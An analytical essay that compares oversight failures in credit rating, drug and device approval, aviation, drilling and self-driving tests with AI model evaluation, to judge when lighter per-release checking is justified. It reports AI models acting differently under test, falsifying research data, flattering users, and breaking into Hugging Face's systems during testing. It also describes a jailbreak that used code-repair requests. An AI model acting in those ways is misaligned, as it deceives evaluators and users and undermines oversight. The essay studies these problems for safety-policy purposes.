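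The volume of CDOs that agencies rated rose from $57 billion in 2001 to $320 billion in 2006, and Kolchinsky's group did not get enough staff to keep up. Many analysts began to do the minimum. Kolchinsky told the Commission that bankers had once submitted their documents a month or two before a deal closed, but later did so only days before, or even afterwards, according to Fortune's *Moody's and the chocolate factory* (2010). This was partly because banks had learned to build CDOs out of contracts that tracked other securities, which let them assemble a CDO in a week instead of months.

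The ratings also became softer in ways that more time would not have fixed. Kolchinsky testified that Moody's had a method ready in October 2006 to limit how much of a CDO could depend on a popular index of subprime securities, but held it back over concerns about market share. Moody's also granted bankers' requests to keep particular analysts off their deals. No manager told the analysts to lower their standards, but the analysts found reasons for their concessions, partly because the underlying loans had performed well until then.

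Kolchinsky may have had a grievance, since Moody's demoted him after he warned that it was about to issue ratings it knew to be wrong, but others described similar problems. Froeba (2010), a lawyer who had worked at Moody's for ten years, testified that an analyst's worst fear had changed from giving a wrong rating to losing market share. *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that staffing at two agencies did not appear to have grown in line with their deals. Some ratings went out while analysts still had unresolved questions.

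Moody's dependence on the banks was one of several causes of its faulty ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission also blamed flawed computer models, too few resources despite record profits, and a lack of public oversight. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the commission's final report, found that Moody's relied almost entirely on its own earlier ratings of the securities inside a CDO and never examined the underlying mortgages. Any mistake in the first rating therefore carried over into the second. The same could happen when an AI company judges a new model by comparing it with an old one.

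Unlike Moody's, METR takes no fees, has no shareholders watching its market share, and does not award a grade that a developer can use to sell a model. Payment alone cannot explain what went wrong at Moody's, because in 2000 the agency could still turn down the telecommunications deal and be pleased about it. Kolchinsky thought Moody's had since lost the ability to refuse deals. He argued that analysts could win concessions only if bankers believed Moody's might refuse a deal, but bankers knew that another agency would accept it.

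AI evaluators have even less of that power. Banking rules relied on ratings, so a bank usually needed one from some agency, while an AI company can often launch a model without any outside assessment. Kolchinsky proposed that the government set minimum standards for all rating agencies, so that agencies would compete on price and service instead of leniency.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

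Drug regulation shows what can happen when a checker's budget depends on meeting deadlines. In 1992, the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees for reviewing their products. In return, the agency promised to decide on most applications within a fixed time. By 2008, it aimed to finish 90% of reviews within ten months, or six for the most urgently needed drugs. Fees then paid for about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs. If it missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

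The arrangement had benefits. The fees paid for more reviewers, and average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported. Patients with serious diseases had campaigned for faster decisions, and patients can also die while a review drags on for years.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in March 2008 that drugs approved shortly before an FDA deadline were more often withdrawn later for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the FDA could not reproduce their figures. An FDA official also pointed out that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

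Carpenter then corrected the data. He admitted omitting four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. The table gives both sets of results, from KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The odds of a problem are the chance that a drug has one divided by the chance that it does not. The odds ratios in the last column are calculated from the rounded percentages and do not adjust for other differences between the drugs.

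| Version | Problems among drugs approved near the deadline | Problems among other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 | 3.4 |

The revised percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With numbers this small, a few corrections can change the result considerably, which helps explain why the two sides argued over individual warnings.

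A later, larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by showing that the deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions. Among the most urgent drugs still awaiting approval, the chance of being approved in a given month was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had fallen nearly twelvefold from that peak. There was no such peak before Congress introduced the deadlines.

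They then compared 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The researchers suspected that the review suffered most in its last stage, when officials settle the wording of the label and plan how to manage a drug's risks.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Andreas Schick, Michael Lanthier and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli argued that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between drugs that could explain the result. When they corrected the data and added those differences to the analysis, the link was no longer statistically significant.

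Later work supports the idea that hurry is harmful, but casts doubt on the role of fees. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at month-end and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths. Regulators had no explicit quota or financial incentive to finish by then, and seem to have rushed to meet their own targets. A checker may therefore be less careful when facing a deadline, even if no money depends on meeting it.

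There is strong evidence that deadlines make decisions bunch together, but the evidence that the 1992 deadlines made drugs less safe is disputed. A planned launch date is a deadline for everyone testing an AI model. If Carpenter and colleagues are right about the last stage, the work most at risk is what evaluators do after running their tests, such as investigating a strange result or deciding what the company should tell the public.

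### When customers and governments need the product

Dependence on a product also makes it harder to withdraw after launch. On a Friday in June 2026, the White House used export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The blogger thezvi wrote in *AI #173* that this caused "all sorts of havoc". Someone set up a website where people could post what Fable had meant to them. Anthropic's staff flew to Washington to meet officials the following Monday, and the models were still unavailable a week after the shutdown.

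The government had acted because Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. By thezvi's account, Fable refused direct requests to hack a server, but a user could ask it to fix some code and learn from the repairs where the code was weak. The government wanted Anthropic to fix this before restoring the model. thezvi argued that Anthropic could not do so without removing much of Fable's ability to write code, which was a large part of what customers were paying for. If that is right, customers depended on the same ability that worried the government.

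Nobody has published an estimate of what the shutdown cost customers, but it could be large, judging by how much companies spend. Meta had been on track to spend billions of dollars a year on Claude and similar tools, according to a report that thezvi quoted, although it was already trying to cut back. Customers also had alternatives. Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still available, and both could easily find the weaknesses in the demonstration that had alarmed the government. Microsoft was considering the Chinese model DeepSeek for one of its products to save money, so at least some large companies thought they could change suppliers.

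Suppose a government withdraws a model only when the expected harm from keeping it in use exceeds the cost of withdrawing it. If a flaw would cause $5 billion of harm and withdrawal would cost $50 million, the government should act once it believes there is a 1% chance that the flaw is real. If customers become so dependent on the model that withdrawal would cost $500 million, that threshold rises to 10%. But wider use also tends to increase the harm, and if the harm and the cost of withdrawal both rise tenfold, the threshold stays at 1%. Dependence weakens oversight in this way only when the cost of withdrawal grows faster than the harm. Good substitutes help prevent that, because customers who can switch to another model lose less.

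Delaying a new model is usually easier on customers than withdrawing one they already use, because they can keep using the old version in the meantime. A security fix is an exception, because users remain exposed while the company tests the fix. But customers usually have more reason to resist checks after a launch than before it, so a company that shortens its tests because it assumes it can always withdraw the model later may find withdrawal harder than expected.

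There is little evidence that governments go easy on AI companies because they need their products. The June shutdown suggests the opposite, because the White House withdrew two of the world's most capable models over a weakness that thezvi considered minor.

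## Did oversight fall in other technologies as they matured?

Oversight fell in several industries. The US aviation regulator let Boeing approve most of its own work on the 737 MAX, offshore regulators fell behind the oil industry as it moved into deeper water, and Uber halved the number of people monitoring each of its self-driving test cars. The US government tightened oversight of medical devices when it began reviewing them in 1976, but later made the most common kind of review easier to pass. However, deaths on American airlines became much rarer over the same decades, and supervision of American nuclear plants grew stricter.

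Four questions make these cases comparable: what needed approval, how the checking behind each approval changed, how the stakes changed, and what followed.

### A new Boeing on an old certificate

In March 2017, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX as a variant of the 737, an airliner it had first certified in 1967. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the MAX was the 12th variant, and Boeing's paperwork listed 201 significant changes from the previous version.

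When a manufacturer changes an approved aircraft, everything the change affects must meet the latest safety rules unless the FAA grants an exception. Boeing got an exception for the 737 MAX that let it leave out a modern crew alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and helps them decide what to deal with first. Such systems had been common on new airliners since 1982. In an internal presentation in June 2012, Boeing staff planned to argue that the system would cost too much for the safety it added, and wanted the finance department's help with "how to structure our cost story". Some experts think the system might have reduced the confusion in the cockpits of the two MAX aircraft that later crashed.

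The most dangerous change was in the software. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made its nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. Boeing presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of an existing system, so the FAA paid it little attention and concentrated on what it considered riskier, such as the engines and landing gear, according to an investigation by the Transportation Department's inspector general reported by the aviation news service AIN (2020). An email from June 2013 records Boeing's plan to call MCAS part of the old system to avoid tougher certification requirements and extra pilot training. A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA agreed to the plan.

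The FAA has used manufacturers' employees in this way for more than 50 years, because those employees know the product and the agency has too few engineers of its own. In 2013, it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the approval, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. These included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

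The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, to oversee some 1,500 Boeing representatives. Under a system the FAA set up in 2005, Boeing appointed these representatives, and they dealt with the FAA's specialists through Boeing managers. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of the representatives reported "undue pressure". One had warned colleagues that year about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation of MCAS, but the warning did not reach the FAA.

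Delegating so much was not unusual. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Boeing's approval came more than five years after it applied, but the part of the review done by people independent of Boeing shrank. The FAA had meant to delegate only well-understood or low-risk work, but it gave up its own check on a new system.

The potential harm from a design flaw grew with sales. Boeing held more than 3,600 orders for the MAX when the FAA approved it, so a single flaw could end up in thousands of aircraft. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia set off MCAS more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed for much the same reason on 10 March 2019, killing 157. One of Boeing's test pilots had earlier taken more than 10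 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and had found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA and was not required to.

Investigators disagree about whether reviewing the MAX as a new aircraft would have prevented the crashes. A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation asked a range of experts, who consistently said that a new certificate would not have brought more rigorous scrutiny. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect" because having the MAX approved as a variant let Boeing avoid many safety rules written since 1967. A panel of regulators from several countries thought the process worked for individual changes but missed their combined effects. The committee's view has some support from Boeing's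 earlier 787, which was reviewed as an all-new design. The FAA still failed to notice that Boeing had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and regulators grounded the aircraft in 2013 after two batteries ignited.

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the Transportation Department's own auditor, its Office of Inspector General, reached similar conclusions in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process gave poor guidance on putting new technology into old models and did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the same office still judged the FAA's handling of problems in Boeing's factories ineffective.

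### Medical devices that resemble older ones

To sell a moderate-risk medical device in the United States, a company usually has to show the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market (the predicate), rather than prove that it is safe. This route is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the law. Before 1976, devices generally needed no review. When Congress introduced reviews that year, it meant 510(k) to be a short-term measure while the FDA sorted existing devices by risk, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011).

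Congress later loosened some rules and tightened others. A 1990 law let a company compare its device with one that had itself been cleared through 510(k), which allowed long chains of comparisons to form, but it also let the FDA demand clinical data when the two devices used different technology. In 1997, Congress exempted most low-risk devices and some moderate-risk ones from clearance, and told the FDA to ask for only the "least burdensome" evidence about new technology. By 2011, 67% of new devices needed no review before sale, about a third came through 510(k), and 1% went through premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective.

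When the FDA clears a device, it finds only that the device is as safe and effective as an earlier one, called its predicate. That finding means little if nobody ever tested the predicate, which the Institute of Medicine found was common. The expert panels that originally sorted devices judged types of device rather than individual products. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how the FDA's loose use of key terms has let it clear heavily altered devices, and even novel ones, as equivalent to established predicates. It also cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that was later recalled.

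*The 510(k) ancestry of a metal-on-metal hip implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the ASR XL, an artificial hip, back more than five decades through 95 different devices, including 52 socket components. DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold the hip, in which a metal ball turned in a metal socket. Redberg told UCSF (2013), her university, that high-risk metal-on-metal hips avoided clinical trials because companies could use the 510(k) route.

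The metal surfaces wore against each other and released particles that raised cobalt and chromium levels in some patients' blood. From 2007, Australia's joint replacement registry reported high failure rates for DePuy's ASR design, as *Framing the failure of medical implants* recounts. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL hips needed a repeat operation within five years, more than four times the figure for all artificial hips. DePuy withdrew the product from Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010, according to a surgeon's blog post that quotes the paper *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2018).

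Most cleared devices were much less risky than an artificial hip. But in 2011 the FDA was still clearing devices in 26 categories that it classed as high-risk (Infection Control Today, 2011).

One faulty hip implant cannot show that the thousands of other devices cleared each year are unsafe. The Institute of Medicine did not believe there was a public-health crisis, and thought the long use of older devices was reason for some confidence in them. It also found the data on devices already in use too poor to settle the question. Even so, it advised Congress to replace 510(k) once the FDA knew enough to design something better. Pilot (2011) replied to critics of 510(k) in *Stifling Medical Device Innovation*, published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, and argued that increasingly burdensome regulation was already driving research to Europe. The Institute of Medicine had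 looked for evidence about innovation and could not tell whether 510(k) helped or hindered it.

### Drilling in deeper water

Until 2010, the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Interior Department, approved offshore wells and inspected the rigs that drilled them. It could halt drilling, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected royalties from them, which gave it a strong interest in letting drilling continue.

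*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, found that the Minerals Management Service's resources had not kept pace with the industry it regulated. The agency's budget reached its lowest point in 1996, just as companies were expanding into deep water. In a 2010 review, the Interior Department's Outer Continental Shelf Safety Oversight Board counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, compared with five for 23 facilities in the Pacific. In the New Orleans district, applications for drilling permits and for changes to them rose by 71%, from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009.

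Meanwhile the Gulf's oil output roughly doubled between 1990 and 2009, and deepwater wells came to supply most of it. These wells can be under very high pressure, and a blowout (an uncontrolled escape of oil and gas) is harder to stop when the wellhead is too deep for divers. On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well, under about 5,000 feet of water, killed 11 workers and sank the Deepwater Horizon rig. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next 87 days.

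The national commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill counted 79 losses of well control in the Gulf of Mexico between 1996 and 2009, none on the scale of the 2010 disaster. As early as 1991, the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, had considered requiring operators to adopt formal safety-management systems, but the industry objected and the systems remained voluntary until after the disaster.

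More inspectors might not have prevented the blowout. The Commission blamed it mainly on mistakes by BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. For example, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them that the cement had not sealed the well. MMS had no rules requiring that test or explaining how to interpret it. It had also reviewed the well's original design much more closely than later changes to the procedure for closing it. A larger staff applying the same rules would probably have approved the same plan.

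### One operator in the car instead of two

When Uber tested self-driving cars on public roads in Arizona, the state had no process for deciding whether a company's tests were safe. The main check was the operators in each car, who were supposed to take over if the software made a mistake. In late 2017, Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one. A spokesman told the New York Times (2018) that the second person had been there to record data, not for safety.

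On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The operator was looking at a phone, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

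The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it closely. The board concluded that Uber had increased this risk by removing the second operator. Uber could have reviewed video from inside its cars to see whether operators were paying attention, but rarely did.

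The stakes were far lower than in the other cases because one car can kill only a few people, though they grew as the cars drove more miles. Reliable software also wasn't the reason Uber dropped the second operator. The New York Times reported that shortly before the crash, Uber was struggling to average 13 miles between operator interventions in Arizona.

### Safer airlines and stricter nuclear oversight

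In the 20 years before 2018, deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95%, according to FAA figures in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death. Much of this improvement came even as the FAA was expanding the system that let manufacturers approve their own work.

The death rate is a poor measure of how well the FAA checked new designs, though. It also depends on pilots, maintenance and air traffic control. Most of the aircraft in use came from designs the FAA had certified years earlier, so weaker certification would take time to affect the rate. The American figures leave out the two MAX crashes because both happened abroad.

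In May 2019, after both crashes, the FAA's acting head was still citing the record of one death in 90 million flights to foreign regulators. One fatal accident in that many flights puts the 95% upper limit on the risk at about one in 19 million per flight. That is excellent evidence about the aircraft that made those flights, but little evidence about a new model with a flaw the others did not have. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the record had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. If that is right, complacency from the safest period in American aviation helped weaken the checks on the next aircraft.

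The American nuclear industry is a clearer example of increased checking. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. That October, a presidential commission described how the belief that nuclear plants were safe enough had grown into a conviction after years without harm to the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency plans, and expanded its programme of placing inspectors permanently at plants. Nuclear power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. According to the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, the number of significant safety events per American reactor fell from 2.38 in 1985 to 0.10 in 1997.

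Nuclear oversight therefore increased as the technology matured, but only after an accident exposed its weaknesses. Other factors may also have helped reduce the number of events, such as operators' growing experience with reactors that changed little from year to year.

### What disasters can and cannot prove

The MAX, the metal hip, Macondo and the Tempe crash are well documented because they ended badly, which makes them a biased sample. In a hypothetical set of 100 industries, 60 lighten their checks as they mature and 40 do not. One in 20 in each group has a disaster, so lighter checks make no difference to the risk. Investigators will still find three disasters that followed a cut in checking, and anyone who read only those three inquiries would think the cut was the cause.

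Inquiries add to the bias because they look for lapses. Boeing, the FAA and others gave the House committee 600,000 pages of records, and few large organisations could release that many without revealing some lapses. An investigator who finds an ignored warning may not know how many similar warnings turned out to be wrong.

The bias can also hide cases in which scrutiny fell. An industry that cuts its checks and avoids disaster rarely attracts a public inquiry, so there is usually no record of what it stopped doing. The disasters therefore cannot show how often scrutiny falls, or how much more likely an accident becomes when it does. They are better evidence of how scrutiny falls, because investigators could read the emails and count the staff.

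A fairer test would be to choose industries before anyone knew how they turned out and compare accident rates between those that reduced their checks and those that did not. The Institute of Medicine's study comes closest because it examined a whole clearance system instead of one failure, but it could not establish whether patients were worse off.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What needed approval | Checking behind each approval | Stakes | What followed |
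|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | A variant of a 1967 airliner | Boeing's share of tasks rose from 32% to 87% | More than 3,600 orders | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| 510(k) devices | Products similar to earlier ones | Introduced in 1976, partly loosened in 1990 and 1997 | Mostly moderate, but some devices were high-risk | About 13% of one hip model needed repeat surgery within five years; no general crisis found |
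| Gulf drilling | Wells, and changes to them | Budget and staff lagged behind activity | Rose as wells went deeper | 11 deaths, nearly five million barrels spilled |
| Uber test cars | Nothing, under Arizona's rules | Operators per car cut from two to one | Low per car, rising with miles driven | One death |
| US airlines | Aircraft designs | More delegated to manufacturers after 2005 | More passengers each year in the 2010s | 95% fall in the death rate over 20 years |
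| US nuclear plants | Reactors and their operation | Tightened after 1979 | High throughout | Far fewer significant events |

The 737 MAX and the hip implant most strongly support the idea that small updates escape scrutiny. In both cases, the company gained from describing its product as close to an old one, and reviewers relied on that description when deciding what to examine. The drilling case shows the effect of volume, because permit applications in New Orleans grew much faster than an office of that size could easily handle.

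The best evidence of complacency after a long safe period comes from aviation and from the years before Three Mile Island. The shuttle Challenger is a clearer example than either, because NASA wrote down its reasons for accepting each damaged seal. Uber is a poor example, because its software was still making frequent mistakes.

Most of the cases involved commercial pressure, though in different forms. Boeing was racing to match a new aircraft from Airbus, and MMS collected royalties from the companies it regulated. The credit-rating agencies had a somewhat different problem, because their customers could take their business to a more lenient rival. American aircraft manufacturers could not switch regulators if they disliked the FAA's decision, but the House committee still found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour.

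### How AI differs

The biggest difference is that Boeing, DePuy and BP all needed a government's permission, while an AI company often doesn't. The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX or kept more of the certification work for itself. When an AI company shortens its own tests, there may be no regulator to notice. Uber in Arizona is the closest match in this respect, but it had a limited fleet of cars, and an AI model can reach millions of people on its first day.

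AI models also change much faster. Boeing produced 12 variants of the 737 in half a century, about one every four years. The hip implant's chain of 95 devices built up over more than five decades. In 2026, Anthropic reached a rate of nine launches in eight months, and a company keeping that pace would pass 95 launches in about seven years. Small differences between one model and the next could therefore add up within a year.

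AI companies can also reverse a bad release quickly. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas the Boeing 737 MAX stayed grounded for 20 months and a patient with a failing hip implant needs another operation. Quick reversal can justify less checking before release, if the company notices the mistake before it does lasting harm.

The regulators' panel found that seemingly small changes to Boeing's aircraft could affect the whole system, including the pilots. Unlike Boeing, an AI developer can't list every way that retraining has changed a model, so the case for a lighter review is weaker than it was for the MAX.

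Unlike aircraft and oil wells, an AI model may also behave better because it is being inspected. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel, because engineers had programmed them to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (2015). Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to the cars and driving them in ordinary traffic.

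## When is less checking per release justified?

Lighter checking does not always make a product more dangerous. American airlines became safer while aircraft manufacturers approved more of their own work. An AI company can defend lighter checking by arguing that old test results still apply to a new model, that software has made testing cheaper, that a limited release reveals faults that tests miss, or that delay deprives people of something useful. Each argument is sound only under conditions that some AI releases have not met.

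### Reusing evidence from a similar model

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can clear a new model by showing that it is broadly less capable than one the developer already considers safe without safeguards. The developer can also show that the new model is about as capable as one that is safe because of its safeguards, and then protect the new model in much the same way. In either case, repeating every test would mostly produce answers the developer already has.

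Anthropic has applied one assessment to several models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued in a 2025 pilot report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and that the same assessment would hold for future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's frontier safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also allows the company to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

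The models have to be alike in whatever the danger depends on, and general test scores only partly show whether they are. The Forum notes that a model with a new way of helping people do laboratory biology may need thorough testing even if it scores below the best models on general tests. The safeguards have to match too. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different restrictions, so a test of what one can do applies to the other, but a test of whether Fable refuses to help a hacker gives little evidence of whether Mythos would.

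OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users failed this condition because older evidence about how the model treated its users no longer applied. Older evidence about biological weapons may still have applied, since the model's dangerous abilities had probably changed little.

### Cheaper tests

Automation can shorten a testing window without reducing the amount of testing, and it lets testers repeat each test far more times. For example, in Apollo Research's test for falsified research data, 100 runs gave a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol's true falsification rate. For GPT-6 Astra, 10,000 runs gave a much narrower interval, about 0.1% to 0.27%.

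These intervals describe how the model behaved in the test, and they matter to the public only if it behaves similarly elsewhere. Apollo could not assume that, because Astra often mentioned being tested. Another 90,000 runs would have narrowed the interval further without showing what Astra does when it believes nobody is testing it.

Automated tests can also underestimate a model if testers do not draw out its full ability. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its recent evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought a serious underestimate was unlikely and began tracking such gaps. Running the same tests at lower cost would not have fixed the omission.

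### Finding faults after a limited release

No team of testers can try as many things as millions of users. Suppose a product has 500 million users and a new version has a flaw that harms one user in a million each week. If each test run stands for one user's week, 10,000 runs have a 1% chance of revealing the flaw. Releasing the version to 1% of users, or five million people, would produce about five cases in the first week. If the company's monitoring detects half of these cases, the company has a 92% chance of noticing at least one and can withdraw the version before the other 495 million users receive it.

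In 2024, Anthropic outlined the kind of monitoring this requires, in a non-binding plan for stronger safeguards. Filters would screen requests and answers immediately. A cheaper model would scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a more capable model. When someone found a new jailbreak, staff would quickly retrain the filters to block it.

A limited release works only if the company can recognise the harm soon and undo it. If monitoring in the example caught one case in 100 instead of one in two, the chance of noticing the flaw in the first week would fall from 92% to 5%. Harm that users enjoy, like GPT-4o's flattery, is especially easy to miss.

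Some releases cannot be undone. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. If OpenAI later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't recall the copies people already have. Such a model needs heavier checks before release. OpenAI sought outside advice on its tests for severe risks, and METR's publications include a review of the methods.

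### What users lose by waiting

A useful model, like an effective drug, does some good every week it is available. Another week of testing is therefore worthwhile for the public only if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the good lost to the delay.

For many releases, users lose less from a delay than it seems, because those who still have the old model lose only the difference between the two versions. That difference is usually small for a small update, so lost benefits are a weak reason to rush one.

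The argument looks weak for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched before Apollo had time for a formal assessment. Claude Opus 4.5 had been on sale since November, so waiting another month would have delayed only the improvement from 4.5 to 4.6 for customers. Anthropic might have lost more, because some customers could have switched to a competitor. But much of that loss would have been the competitor's gain, so it should count for less in deciding what is best for the public.

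### Whether release is the right time to check

A different argument for lighter release checks is that checks at release come too late. In a post on X reported by Axios in July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, wrote that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a smart, misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face's systems during safety testing, before any public launch. A longer testing window would not have prevented that break-in, and might have given the models more chances to attempt one.

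METR had made a similar argument in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The essay recommended that companies monitor their internal use of AI more closely, disclose dangerous abilities even in unreleased models, and give whistleblowers much stronger protection. It acknowledged that openness can conflict with security.

Companies also use models internally that are more capable than any they sell, so outsiders can miss some of the progress. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the internal models revealed a broader acceleration.

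Hobbhahn's argument is strongest for harm that a model causes on its own. It is weaker for misuse, because a person with little scientific training who wants help making a biological weapon usually needs access to a model, and a public release can provide it. A company that stopped testing for misuse at launch because internal use had become dangerous would leave that risk unchecked. Apollo also has an interest here, since it is an external evaluator arguing for early, deep access that it would itself receive, but the Hugging Face break-in supports Hobbhahn's point regardless of his interests.

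### From single models to whole companies

If much of the danger arises inside a company, it makes sense to assess the company as well as its products. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists risk assessment as one of the organisation's three main areas of work, alongside measuring AI abilities and monitoring. METR has since done two such assessments.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined the risk that AI agents used inside four companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR ran four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended tasks, and combined the results with what the companies told it. It first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its confidential information could appear in the public report, and received a draft of that report a week before publication.

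The second exercise took place only at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic also gave METR data about how it trains its models and a forecast of how a future model would perform.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
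|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Dates | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
| Subject | Risks from AI agents used inside the companies | How far AI speeds up AI research |
| Access | The most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information about use and monitoring | Internal data on training, computing power, staffing and AI use, plus interviews |
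| Public report | 19 May 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR considers periodic assessment of companies much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its launch. One reason is that broader analysis and deeper access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

Assessing companies twice a year would probably also take less staff time than assessing every launch. An assessment that occupies two and a half people for eleven weeks takes 27.5 person-weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI together were launching about 19 major models a year in 2026, so assessing each launch this thoroughly would take more than 500 person-weeks a year. Assessing each company twice a year would take 110.

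However, METR designed the four-company exercise partly to keep the companies willing to take part. METR disclosed that it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no company has to join.

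### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has adopted a similar schedule for its own reporting. It still publishes system cards with new models. Under version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, it also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has just launched a model. The first report came out in February 2026 and the next in August.

A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must explain the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and say whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also review decisions to use such models internally that it made since the last report, and say whether those decisions still look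 reasonable. A system card written for a launch cannot assess that launch in hindsight.

Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports within 30 days of either of two events. The first is the public release of a model that Anthropic judges significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models.

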